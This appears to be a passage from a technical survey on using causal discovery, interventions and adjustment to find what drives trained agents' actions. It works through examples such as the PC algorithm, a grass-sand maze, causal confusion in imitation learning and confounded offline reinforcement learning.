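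Suppose sales and spoilage vary independently of each other and both lower the stock, which theft also changes by unpredictable amounts. The agent decides how much to order from the stock level alone, with some randomness in its choice. The true graph is then

sales → stock ← spoilage, with stock → order

The algorithm starts from a log of these four variables and proceeds as follows.

1. It connects every pair of variables with an undirected edge, which gives six edges.
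2. It removes the edge between any two variables that are independent. Sales and spoilage are, so five edges remain.
3. It removes the edge between any two variables that become independent once we know a third, then once we know two others, and so on. Given the stock, neither sales nor spoilage carries any further information about the order. Three edges remain, and all of them meet at the stock.
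4. It looks for v-structures, in which two unconnected variables both point at a third. Sales and spoilage were independent before the algorithm took the stock into account. If the stock caused both, or stood between them in a chain, they would have been dependent at that point. The stock must therefore be their common effect, which gives sales → stock ← spoilage.
5. It directs the remaining edges so that no new v-structure appears. An arrow from order to stock would make sales and orders independent causes of the stock, but in the log they are dependent. The arrow must run from stock to order.

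The algorithm has recovered the whole graph without anyone intervening on the agent, but it relied on two assumptions that connect graphs with data. The causal Markov condition is the assumption that, given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything it does not influence. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Without faithfulness, steps 2 and 3 are unjustified, because an arrow could exist without producing any dependence in the data. The algorithm also requires that the samples be independent and that no two recorded variables share an unrecorded cause.

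### Graphs that fit the same log

The stock example works because sales and spoilage meet at the stock. The two-signal controller has no such meeting point. Suppose its policy is slightly random, so that the valve usually but not always follows the sensor. Three graphs then fit the log:

- lamp ← sensor → valve (the original plant)
- lamp → sensor → valve (the rewired plant)
- lamp ← sensor ← valve

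Each of these graphs implies that the lamp and the valve are independent given the sensor, and none implies any other independence. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent. *Structural Causal Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Luczkow, 2020) gives the standard test: two graphs are equivalent if they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures. Three variables allow 25 graphs without cycles, which fall into 11 equivalence classes. For the controller, the PC algorithm would return lamp – sensor – valve with no arrowheads.

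*Learning by Doing* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that both main families of algorithms, including the one that scores whole graphs by how well they fit the data, can only narrow the answer to an equivalence class of graphs. More data would not narrow that class further.

Time order determines the direction of many arrows that would otherwise be ambiguous, since effects do not precede their causes. Luczkow states that if a system repeats the same causal pattern at every time step and no variable influences another within a step, its graph is the only member of its equivalence class. Agents' logs nearly meet this condition. The action depends on the state in the same step, but we already know the direction of that arrow. The direction remains ambiguous between state variables that influence each other faster than the log records them, as the lamp and the sensor do.

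The shape of the noise can sometimes settle those cases. An additive-noise model assumes that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise independent of the cause, Y = f(X) + ε. Suppose a car's speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the speedometer adds an error of up to 5 in either direction. At every true speed, the readings spread over the same range. But the range of possible true speeds depends on the reading. If the reading is 50, the true speed could be anywhere from 45 to 55, but if it is 105, the true speed must be 100. The model therefore fits only when speed is treated as the cause and the reading as the effect.

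Glymour and colleagues list the limits of this approach. The asymmetry disappears when the relation is linear and both the cause and the noise are Gaussian. If f can be any function, independent noise can be found in both directions. Direction is also hard to recover for discrete variables, especially those with few values, such as the actions of many agents. A deterministic policy has no noise to examine.

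When explaining a policy, it is less important to find the direction of edges than to find which variables have an edge into the action. Time order and noise assumptions mainly help orient the edges between state variables, whose directions matter for total effects. Deciding whether an edge into the action exists still depends on the independence tests, and therefore on faithfulness.

### How agents' logs break the assumptions

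*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists three ways faithfulness can fail: deterministic relations, paths that cancel, and exclusive-or relations. All three are plausible in trained agents, and deterministic relations are common.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) illustrates determinism with a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is an exact function of X. Once X is known, Y adds no information about Z, so the PC algorithm deletes the edge between Y and Z, even though Y is Z's only direct cause. It also correctly deletes the edge between X and Z. For example, X could be the stock, Y the order and Z the next delivery. If the agent always orders the same amount at the same stock level, the resulting graph shows no effect of orders on deliveries.

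If, in addition, every stock level leads to a different order, the algorithm also fails on the four-variable example. The order then determines the stock, so stock is independent of both sales and spoilage given the order. The algorithm therefore deletes the edges from sales and spoilage to stock, leaving only the edge between stock and order.

Some algorithms first look for deterministic relations, for instance by computing conditional entropies. According to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), these algorithms still recover only an equivalence class and do not allow for hidden confounders.

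Redundant features cause the same problem. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that near-deterministic relations are expected among almost indistinguishable variables, such as neighbouring points on a weather grid. Neighbouring pixels and successive frames of a game are similarly alike. In the extreme case of a perfect lamp, the lamp, the sensor and the valve always agree, so any two of them are independent given the third. The PC algorithm deletes two of the three edges, and the order of its tests determines which one remains. PC-stable, a variant described in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, removes this dependence on order by running all tests of a given size before deleting anything, but here it would delete all three edges.

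*A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) gives a basic case in which two causal paths cancel. X affects Z both directly, with strength c, and through Y, with strengths a and b. If ab + c = 0, X and Z are uncorrelated. The paper calls such cases very rare, which is reasonable for arbitrary systems, but a good controller produces them by design. Suppose each sale lowers tomorrow's stock by one and also leads the agent to order one replacement, so that a = 1, b = 1 and c = −1. Sales and tomorrow's stock are then uncorrelated because the agent's orders offset the sales.

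In the exclusive-or policy, neither signal alone is associated with the valve. The PC algorithm therefore deletes both edges in step 2, before it tests the signals jointly, and returns a graph with no edges.

Positivity fails in two ways. A deterministic policy takes only one action in each state, so the log has no other actions to compare it with, which makes it hard to learn what the actions do. Learning what drives the actions requires varied states, and competent agents reduce that variety. For example, an agent that reorders whenever stock falls to 20 will rarely have a stock of 2. Two policies that agree when stock is above 15 and differ completely below it would leave the same log, and running the agent for longer would mostly add more of the same states. When an intervention forces an event that would never happen otherwise, such as a lava tile appearing next to the agent, the existing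 runs contain no examples of what follows, so Déletang and colleagues generate new runs.

The variables that matter can also change from one state to the next. Luczkow's example is a box of bouncing spheres. At any moment, a sphere's next position depends on another sphere only if the two are about to collide, so the graph for a single step is nearly empty. Over a long run every pair collides, so a single graph for the whole log connects every sphere to every other. A driving policy may likewise respond to the car ahead at 10 metres and ignore it at 300. In a graph of the whole log, an arrow means only that the variable matters in some states. But if a variable matters in only one step out of 1,000, a log of 10,000 steps contains about ten useful examples, and a test that pools all the steps will probably miss the dependence.

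Luczkow proposes learning two functions, one that outputs a graph for the current state and one that uses this graph to predict the next state. *Causal Process Models* (2025) takes a similar approach with images, building a new graph of interactions at each time step. Both methods model the environment, but the same idea could apply to a policy.

Consecutive steps of an episode resemble each other, but the PC algorithm's guarantee assumes independent samples. A log of 10,000 steps may therefore support far weaker conclusions than 10,000 independent samples would.

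### Why conditional independence is hard to test

So far we have assumed that the algorithm gets every independence right. In practice it has to run a statistical test for each one. A useful test has a low level, which is the highest probability of a false alarm, and a high power, which is the probability of detecting a dependence that exists.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that a test of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z has no useful power if it must limit false alarms for every distribution of the data. If the false-alarm rate must be at most 5%, for example, the test's power is also at most 5%, against every possible dependence and at every sample size. Ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time would work as well.

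It is difficult to test whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z. Without Z, we can shuffle the values of Y and check whether the real pairs look different from the shuffled ones. With a continuous Z, no two steps in the log share the same value, so we can't hold Z fixed and compare. If we instead compare steps with similar values of Z, X and Y may appear dependent only because both respond to the small differences in Z that remain. If Z has only a few possible values, we can avoid this problem by running a separate test for each value.

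Testing is still useful despite the theorem, but every test relies on assumptions about the data. Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumptions are fairly easy to judge. It predicts X and Y separately from Z and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. It controls the false-alarm rate if both predictions improve quickly enough as the sample grows, but it can miss some dependences entirely. Under the exclusive-or policy, for example, the valve follows the first signal when the second is off and does the opposite when the second is on. The two correlations cancel, so the test misses the valve's dependence on the first signal even after conditioning on the second.

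*Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that a single incorrect test result can affect the entire graph, because later steps build on the edges that earlier steps left. Glymour and colleagues add that the general guarantee for such algorithms applies only in the limit of unlimited data, so it provides neither error probabilities for a finite log nor confidence intervals for the graph.

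Causal discovery from observational data can still narrow the search for causes. Glymour and colleagues describe a study of which genes influence flowering time in thale cress. The researchers had 47 samples and measurements of 21,326 genes. They ran the PC algorithm on 100 random halves of the data and ranked the genes by their estimated effects. The top 25 included five genes already known to affect flowering time. Viable mutant plants were readily available for nine of the others, and four of those nine genes also turned out to affect flowering time. Similarly, a causal graph learned from an agent's logs may be most useful for choosing which variables to test in experiments.

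Shah and Peters mention that conditional independence is testable when we know the distribution of X given Z. This exception is part of why experiments are valuable, since an experimenter who sets X at random knows that distribution exactly.

### How many interventions are enough?

The earlier experiment with red and blue agents that step together is the simplest case of Markov equivalence. Déletang and colleagues could write the joint probability of the two steps as P(blue)P(red | blue), with blue leading, or as P(red)P(blue | red), with red leading. The two expressions are equal by the rules of probability, so observation could not identify the leader. Time order did not help because the agents moved simultaneously.

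Forcing red to step left made the two expressions differ. If blue leads, it ignores the push and goes left half the time, but if red leads, blue usually follows. The probability that blue leads was 0.361 after a match and 0.823 after a mismatch. These values imply that the copier matches its leader about 89% of the time, since 0.5/(0.5 + 0.89) is 0.36 and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.11) is 0.82. A mismatch is therefore much stronger evidence than a match, but at the same rates, five matches in five pushes would make it about 95% likely that red leads.

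With more variables, the number of experiments depends on how many variables we can randomise at once. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many it takes to determine a complete causal graph over N variables:

| Variables randomised per experiment | Experiments needed in the worst case | For N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
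| one | N − 1 | 15 |
| at most k, with k < N/2 | (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k | 7 (with k = 4) |
| any number | log₂ N + 1 | 5 |

Fewer experiments are needed because each one can test many pairs of variables at once. To settle a pair, we need one test that randomises only the first variable, to learn whether it influences the second, and one that randomises neither, to learn whether they are connected. Randomising half of the N variables tests N²/4 pairs for direction in a single experiment. The next experiment splits each half again and randomises one part of each, and we repeat this until every pair has been split. This takes log₂ N experiments, plus one round of observation without randomising to test every pair for a connection.

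These counts hold if there are no hidden common causes, no feedback and no selection of which cases enter the data. They also require faithfulness, and each experiment must reveal every independence without error, so an "experiment" here means unlimited data under one arrangement. Unrolling an agent's loop over time removes the feedback, but each state variable then counts as a separate variable at every step.

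Finding the inputs that a policy uses is a smaller task than recovering the whole graph. If we randomise all the state variables independently and leave the action alone, one experiment tests the direction between each state variable and the action. Under the same assumptions, this is enough to find the direct effects. Determinism is not a problem here because the inputs no longer determine each other. The analyst can also detect the exclusive-or policy if they examine each signal with the other known. However, many of the random combinations will be off-distribution.

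### Learning what an agent can do by questioning it

In *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, Verma and Srivastava (2021) let an algorithm choose the experiments. Their system treats the agent as a black box and returns a symbolic model of it in the user's vocabulary. The user supplies statements that can be true or false, such as "truck t is at location l", and the agent supplies the names of its actions. For each query, the system picks a starting state and a sequence of actions. The agent tries to carry out the sequence in a simulator, then reports how many steps succeeded and what state resulted. Varying the starting state reveals each action's preconditions, and varying the actions reveals their effects.

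One example is a delivery robot that has only handled blue crates. A program that learns from its logs may conclude that a crate has to be blue before the robot can deliver it. Some such programs discard any feature that no action changes, which would remove colour, but this fails if one of the available actions is painting. A system that questions the robot can instead start it with a crate of another colour to test whether colour matters.

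Verma and Srivastava tested the system on ten standard planning problems. The smallest, with 5 possible statements and 3 actions, took 17 queries. The one with the most statements had 100 statements and 10 actions, and took 535 queries. On two further problems in which a simulator reported states as images, the system recovered the correct model in 201 and 252 queries. A rival program that learned from randomly generated action sequences sometimes came close to the right model sooner, but its accuracy rose and fell as it received more data, so it was hard to know when to stop.

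The method requires a deterministic and fully observable setting. The resulting model describes when each action is possible and what it changes, but doesn't identify which variables drive the agent's actions. For example, it can show that the robot is able to deliver a red crate, but not what makes the robot choose the red crate over the blue one.

Much of the work combining causal discovery with reinforcement learning studies the effects of actions. Cai and colleagues treat an agent's actions as interventions and use them to learn how faults trigger one another in a simulated communication network. The agent then limits its choices to likely root causes. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) adds random changes to a trained agent's actions and looks for the patterns in states and actions that best explain the total reward. These patterns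 explain why the policy succeeds or fails, but the variables involved may differ from those that drive its choices.

### Predicting an agent that makes a new choice

Even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour in one environment may not determine what it would do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive exact limits on such predictions for an agent that acts as if it had a world model (a structural causal model of its surroundings) and picks the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that for every decision, its model predicts the same probabilities as the real training environment. The observer knows these probabilities and sees the utility, but not the model.

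The observer must have data on every decision in every situation. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement rules out fully deterministic policies, but suggest it may be reasonable if the agent explores before it settles on a course of action. Data from exploration works for learning about the environment, which stays the same during training, but it would work less well for finding a policy's inputs, because the policy changes while the agent explores.

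Now suppose that someone sets a variable Z to the value z, and the agent knows about it. Can the observer rule out any decision? For an agent that sees no further context before it decides, and a utility that is either 0 or 1, the theorem says that decision d* can be ruled out exactly when some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z, Y = 1) > P_d*(z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d*(z)

The subscript shows which decision the agent takes. The left side is the lowest success rate that d could have after the change, found by counting the successes among cases where Z already had the value z and assuming that d fails in all the others. The right side is the highest rate that d* could have, assuming success in all the others. If the lowest rate for d is above the highest rate for d*, no grounded agent would choose d*. Otherwise, two world models fit all the data but differ on which decision is better.

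Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients belong to one of five equally common types, which nobody can observe, and their blood pressure Z is either 0 or 1. A second drug then fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1. The table shows whether each treatment succeeds (1) or fails (0) for each type of patient, both before the second drug and, under two possible world models, after it.

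| Patient type | Z before | Before: treatment 0 / 1 | After, model A: treatment 0 / 1 | After, model B: treatment 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Success rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

The models agree on everything that happened before the second drug, and on types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. They differ only on patients for whom the drug creates a new situation. An agent with model A would choose treatment 1 and an agent with model B would choose treatment 0, but the observer could not determine from any record of past behaviour which model the agent has.

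The theorem leads to the same conclusion. Treatment 1 is guaranteed only a 40% success rate, while treatment 0 could reach 80%, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. The observer can't rule out treatment 1 either, because it could reach 100%, while treatment 0 is guaranteed only 20%. In training, treatment 1 always worked for patients with a blood pressure of 1, the new situation, and treatment 0 worked half the time. If those rates held and more than two thirds of the patients in training had had that blood pressure, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0.

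The range of possible models is narrower when the agent has experience of several environments, and wider under looser assumptions. In the medical example, treatment 1 could be worse than treatment 0 by at most 40 percentage points after the change. If the agent's predictions only approximately match reality, with probabilities off by up to 0.1, the maximum rises to 55 percentage points. If the agent knows that something about Z has changed but nobody specifies how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the data.

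These limits apply to an agent that learns of a change and works out a new choice. A trained network with a fixed policy doesn't do this. In the medical example, the agent decides without seeing blood pressure. A fixed policy trained on these patients would prescribe treatment 1, which worked more often, and would keep prescribing it after the second drug arrived. It would do so under both model A and model B, because none of its inputs carries information about the change. Bellot and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that the inputs of a fixed policy are impossible to find. But an analyst who has found them all still can't predict what the agent would choose after replanning or retraining to account for the second drug.

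## How do hidden common causes distort what the logs show?

The inputs that drive a fixed policy are easiest to find when the log contains all of them. In the loop that Déletang and colleagues describe, the action depends only on chance and on the agent's memory state. So if the log records the memory state mₜ, and the policy's random draws are independent of the world's, then

P(aₜ | do(mₜ)) = P(aₜ | mₜ)

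The agent then brakes as often when it reaches a given memory state on its own as it would if someone put it in that state. No hidden variable can confound the inputs and the action, because a confounder would need its own arrow into the action, and there isn't one. For an agent without memory, the same holds for the current observation.

This guarantee applies to the inputs jointly. To isolate the effect of one input, the analyst still has to compare steps that differ in that input but match on all the others, and positivity requires the log to contain such steps.

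### Inputs that nobody recorded

Logs of human behaviour rarely contain everything the human saw. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, adapt an example in which a drone films traffic from above. The footage shows the cars' positions but not their tail lights, and drivers brake partly because of the tail light in front of them.

Suppose one driver looks only at that light and brakes whenever it is on. When the car ahead brakes, its light comes on and the gap closes. If the light is on in 80% of the steps with a closing gap and 5% of the others, the drone's log will show the driver braking at those same rates. The closing gap then appears to raise the probability of braking by 0.75, but its actual effect is zero. A longer log would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

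A missing input also distorts what the log shows about an action's consequences. In Schulte and Poupart's main example, an athlete shoots exactly when healthy and close to the goal, and scores if the goalkeeper is not healthy. An injured athlete's shot never goes in. The athlete and the goalkeeper are each healthy half the time. A coach who can't see the athlete's health finds that half of the shots from close range go in. But if the coach ordered a shot from close range, it would go in only a quarter of the time, because the athlete would be injured half the time. The athlete knows their own health, and when they are healthy, the observed and interventional probabilities are both one half.

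The memory that a recurrent agent carries from step to step can also be a hidden common cause when the log stores only the current observation at each step. For example, a robot might pass a warning sign, slow down because of it, and turn left a minute later because it remembers the sign. Low speed and left turns will then be correlated in the log, although the speed has no effect on the turn. The memory is built from earlier observations, so a log of all observations since the start of the episode would contain the same information, provided that the memory updates involve no unrecorded randomness. But two episodes rarely have identical histories, so the analyst can't simply compare steps with the same history.

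### Adjustment and the grass-sand maze

When an analyst has recorded the right variables, a calculation called adjustment can remove confounding. Déletang and colleagues used it in a T-shaped maze where a reward pill lies at the end of the left or right arm and the floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where each floor type always came with the pill on the same side. Agent B trained with all four combinations. Each test run started from one of agent A's two training mazes. The researchers then decided at random whether to move the pill to the other arm, and recorded where the agent ended up. They randomised the floor in the same way. The probabilities below are estimates from 1,000 runs.

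| Probability that the agent goes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| left, when the pill is left in the logs | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| right, when the pill is right in the logs | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| left, under do(pill = left) | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| right, under do(pill = right) | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| left, under do(floor = grass) | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| right, under do(floor = sand) | 0.987 | 0.497 |

In the logs, both agents look as if they go to the pill. Under intervention, moving the pill from right to left raises agent A's probability of going left from 0.527 to 0.536, an effect of 0.009. For agent B the effect is 0.992. Changing the floor from sand to grass has an effect of 0.983 on agent A and 0.012 on agent B. (The technical report's text pairs sand with left in agent A's training, while its results have the agent going left on grass. One of the two must have its labels swapped, but this doesn't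 affect the conclusion.)

The observed and interventional probabilities average the same quantities with different weights:

P(left | pill left) = Σ_f P(left | floor f, pill left) · P(floor f | pill left)

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ_f P(left | floor f, pill left) · P(floor f)

The second line is the adjustment formula. In the logs, a pill on the left always appears with grass, so the first sum has a single term, 0.996. Placing the pill by hand provides no information about the floor, so grass and sand have their ordinary weights of about one half each in the second sum.

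The formula is valid when the variables we adjust for meet the back-door criterion. Wang, Chen and Yao (2025), in *Policy-Guided Causal State Representation for Offline Reinforcement Learning Recommendation*, state its two conditions: none of these variables may be an effect of the cause under study, and together they must block every path between cause and outcome that begins with an arrow into the cause. In the maze, the only such path is pill ← designer's rule → floor → choice. Adjusting for the floor blocks this path, so we don't need to record the rule.

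But the analyst can't evaluate the formula from the matched mazes alone. The formula includes the probability that the agent goes left when the pill is on the left and the floor is sand, and that combination never occurs in those mazes. This probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the logs only narrow P(left | do(pill left)) to between 0.498 and 0.998. Agent A is near the bottom of that range and agent B is near the top. Moving the pill at random produces runs with the missing combination.

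Unlike adjustment, randomisation also works when the analyst has never thought of the floor. It would show that agent A isn't following the pill, but not what the agent is following. Déletang and colleagues warn that finding this out can be much harder.

### Features tied together by the training data

Large robot datasets have the same structure as Agent A's artificial maze. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes that separate laboratories recorded in their own rooms with their own cameras. They fine-tuned π0, a general-purpose robot policy, on data in which viewpoint A always came with instruction C and viewpoint B with instruction D. When they gave the robot instruction D from viewpoint A, it carried out instruction C.

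Their explanation uses mutual information. Suppose two equally large sub-datasets share no viewpoints or instructions, and viewpoint and instruction vary independently within each. The mutual information between viewpoint and instruction, divided by the average of their entropies, is then 4/(C + 4), where C is the sum, in bits, of the viewpoint and instruction entropies within both sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset has one viewpoint and one instruction, C is 0 and the ratio is 1, so the viewpoint fully determines the instruction. If each has 16 equally likely viewpoints and 16 equally likely instructions, C is 16 and the ratio is 0.2.

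In both cases, the viewpoint still gives 1 bit of information about which sub-dataset an episode came from. More variety makes this bit a smaller share of the information the robot needs. Removing it requires the sub-datasets to overlap, for instance by showing the same tasks from both sets of viewpoints. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise argues that more data helps only if it introduces the relevant variation.

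Such links can also mislead people diagnosing a failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred more often with one background colour. One diagnostic method trained classifiers to tell failed states from successful ones, and it appears to have attributed failures to the stacked book when the white background caused them. Another method traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulling against white. After the researchers rebalanced the data accordingly, the robot succeeded in 84% of trials.

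### When the previous action predicts the next one

In imitation learning, a network learns to predict an expert's actions from recorded observations and then takes control. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates a typical failure with two driving networks. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the brake is on. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the expert's braking well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the indicator is already on.

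To test whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in five tasks. These were MountainCar, in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill, Hopper, in which a robot hops, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where the previous action appeared as a small digit on the screen. They compared networks that saw the previous action with networks of the same architecture, trained on the same demonstrations, that did not. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But when put in control, those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the digit played worse than the comparison network even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

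Published results from a driving simulation show the same pattern. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). When driving, it covered about half the distance the other policy did and had 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38.

More information hurts here because experts tend to keep doing what they are doing. If a driver starts or stops braking once in 50 steps, a network that copies the driver's last action is right 98% of the time. But once the network is driving, the last action is its own, so if it only copies, it will never start braking, and if it brakes by mistake, it will keep braking.

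The first of the remedy's two stages trains a single network to act from any subset of the input variables. During training, a random list G of zeros and ones hides some variables, and the network also receives G so that it can distinguish a hidden variable from one whose value is zero. With n variables, the network contains 2ⁿ policies, one for each subset, which makes 8 for the three variables of MountainCar and 16,384 for the 14 of Hopper.

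The second stage searches for the right subset of variables by intervention. In one version, the algorithm picks a subset, runs the corresponding policy for an episode, and records the return. It fits a linear score with one weight per variable, so that subsets with high returns become more likely to be tried, and finally selects the most likely subset. In the other version, it finds the states where the policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do there.

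On MountainCar and Hopper, the first version closed most of the performance gap within tens of episodes, and the variables it kept were the true causes. GAIL, a rival method, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Expert queries also helped on both tasks. DAgger, the standard way of querying an expert, needed hundreds of queries to get similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

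Running the policies worked on the Atari games after a second network had compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, but expert queries didn't. On Pong and UpNDown, running the policies fully offset the effect of the added digit. In Pong, the discarded variables encoded that digit, and the remaining ones encoded the ball and paddles. The method needs variables that each represent one thing. Mixing MountainCar's three variables by a random rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 with policy runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

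The version that uses returns selects the variables that help the imitator earn reward, so it would probably include a useful variable even if the expert ignored it. This further limits how well it explains the expert.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute that this is a causal problem. De Haan and colleagues had named the previous state and action as the confounder, but both are in the data, so they can be adjusted for. With unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent the expert's policy, ordinary imitation would recover that policy. Spencer and colleagues blame limited data, networks that can't represent the expert's policy, and feedback, in which an early mistake changes later inputs and leads to more mistakes. If a network errs with probability ε on the expert's states, its total number of errors over T steps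 can grow as T²ε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that bound is 100 errors, or an error at every step. Access to an expert during training reduces the growth to Tε, which is about one error in this example.

Spencer and colleagues seem right about these benchmarks. Once we know the variables the expert used, the previous action adds no information, just as the lamp adds none once we know the sensor. But the two rules differ in so few recorded steps that training can easily produce the wrong one. The remedy of de Haan and colleagues works because it creates more steps where they differ. Both groups agree that a truly unrecorded cause would cause problems even with unlimited data.

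The confusion is part of the imitator's policy, so an accurate explanation of the imitator has to include it. The expert braked for the pedestrian, but the first driving network brakes for the indicator light, so it is wrong to explain the network's braking by the pedestrian.

Researchers still report this "copycat problem" in new systems. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes remedies for driving programs, such as hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples. *GABRIL* (2025) trains networks to attend to what human experts looked at, which helps them ignore irrelevant parts of an image but isn't designed to stop them from copying past actions. Removing the copied input may not be enough either. The drone policy in *Aero-VPA* (2026) copied its last velocity command, and when the developers withheld that command, it relied on the measured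 velocity instead.

### Detecting and breaking false links

*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) adapted the idea of training on every subset of variables to check reinforcement learning agents before deployment. The method first finds critical states, where the agent's expected return is higher than in any state it could reach next, such as when it drops off a passenger. In each critical state, it sets a single feature to a new value, keeping only changes that lead to states the agent has almost never visited. It then runs the agent for a few steps alongside policies trained on subsets of the features. If the agent fails and one of the other policies does much better, the method reports that the agent relies on a spurious feature. If all of them fail, the change has probably made the task impossible.

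One test used a simulated taxi. The researchers added a description of the passenger that usually predicted the destination, and trained an agent to rely on that description by scrambling the destination. The method found 16 critical states and tried an average of 8.81 changes in each. It reported a problem in four states, the drop-offs at the four possible destinations, and none at pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter yet.

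In the second test, an agent had learned to follow the car in front and ignore the traffic light. The method detected this in the one dangerous situation, when the car in front ran a red light. The agent couldn't always ignore the other car, because in other states it had to avoid a collision. The right set of features therefore depended on the state, whereas de Haan and colleagues had assumed a single set for the whole task. After Gajcin and Dusparic retrained each agent to use the proposed features in the problem states, the method detected no problems.

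These demonstrations used planted faults. The researchers considered only 4 of the 32 possible feature subsets in the taxi task and 3 of the 64 in the traffic task, and the correct ones were among them. They also identified the affected regions of the state space by hand. If a fault had not been planted, such a restricted search could miss the subset that matters.

In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) have an agent test for false causal links by changing its behaviour. Their method recovers causal links in the environment, which matter for total effects, but not those in the agent's policy. In their grid world, the agent eats food to restore its health and collects keys to open chests. The nearest key is usually on the way to the food, so the agent nearly always has a key when it eats, and a model fitted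 to its logs falsely represents keys as improving health. To discover the mistake, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat.

The researchers train the agent to seek out such situations by changing its reward. They compared three designs:

- **Edge** tests one arrow. If the model has keys raising health, the agent earns reward for having many keys and low health at once.
- **Node** rewards the agent for bringing one variable to a chosen value while otherwise behaving much as before.
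- **Loss** rewards the agent wherever the current model predicts badly.

After each round, the researchers refit the model to all the data so far and compute a new reward. In a world with randomly placed items, even random behaviour produced the correct graph. In two worlds where the key was near the food or came before it, random behaviour and ordinary reward-seeking almost never produced the correct graph, and the interventions did so more often. The researchers compared Loss, Edge and Node in one world, and Loss did best there because Edge and Node first have to choose the right arrow or variable to test.

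Volodin and colleagues also prove that random behaviour is enough when the true graph predicts the data without error, because it eventually produces every sequence of actions. When the data are noisy, rare evidence gets outweighed. If an informative situation requires 20 particular choices in a row, each between two actions, random behaviour reaches it about once in a million attempts.

### Learning from confounded records

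Most recent work on hidden confounders concerns offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from records of someone else's behaviour. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the basic case, in which an earlier agent chose its action after seeing X and U, but the records contain only X, the action and the outcome. The learner needs P(outcome | X, do(action)) but can only estimate P(outcome | X, action). In the coach's case, U was the athlete's health.

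Some methods assume that hidden common causes don't distort their estimates. Wang and colleagues prove that they can identify the effects of recommendations from a recommender system's logs, but the proof assumes that the recorded state blocks every back-door path. If the system that made the logged recommendations also used a customer's location and the log omits it, the proof doesn't apply.

Others look for proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden one. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, show that proxies can identify the expected reward if certain relations between them and the hidden context are invertible, which roughly means that different contexts affect the proxies in distinguishable ways. A third approach produces a range of answers. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes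 this approach for medical records in which the doctor's intuition influenced the treatment. The analyst assumes a limit on how strong that influence could be and computes every policy value consistent with the limit.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that rewards lie between known limits. For a single decision, their lower bound on the expected reward of an action is

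P(action | state) × average observed reward + P(other actions | state) × lowest possible reward

The lower bound uses the recorded results for cases where the demonstrator chose the action and assumes the worst possible result for all the others. For the athlete close to goal, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25, which happens to be the true success rate of an ordered shot. Assuming the best possible result instead gives an upper bound of 0.75. For longer tasks, the lower bound also assumes the worst possible next state whenever the demonstrator did something else.

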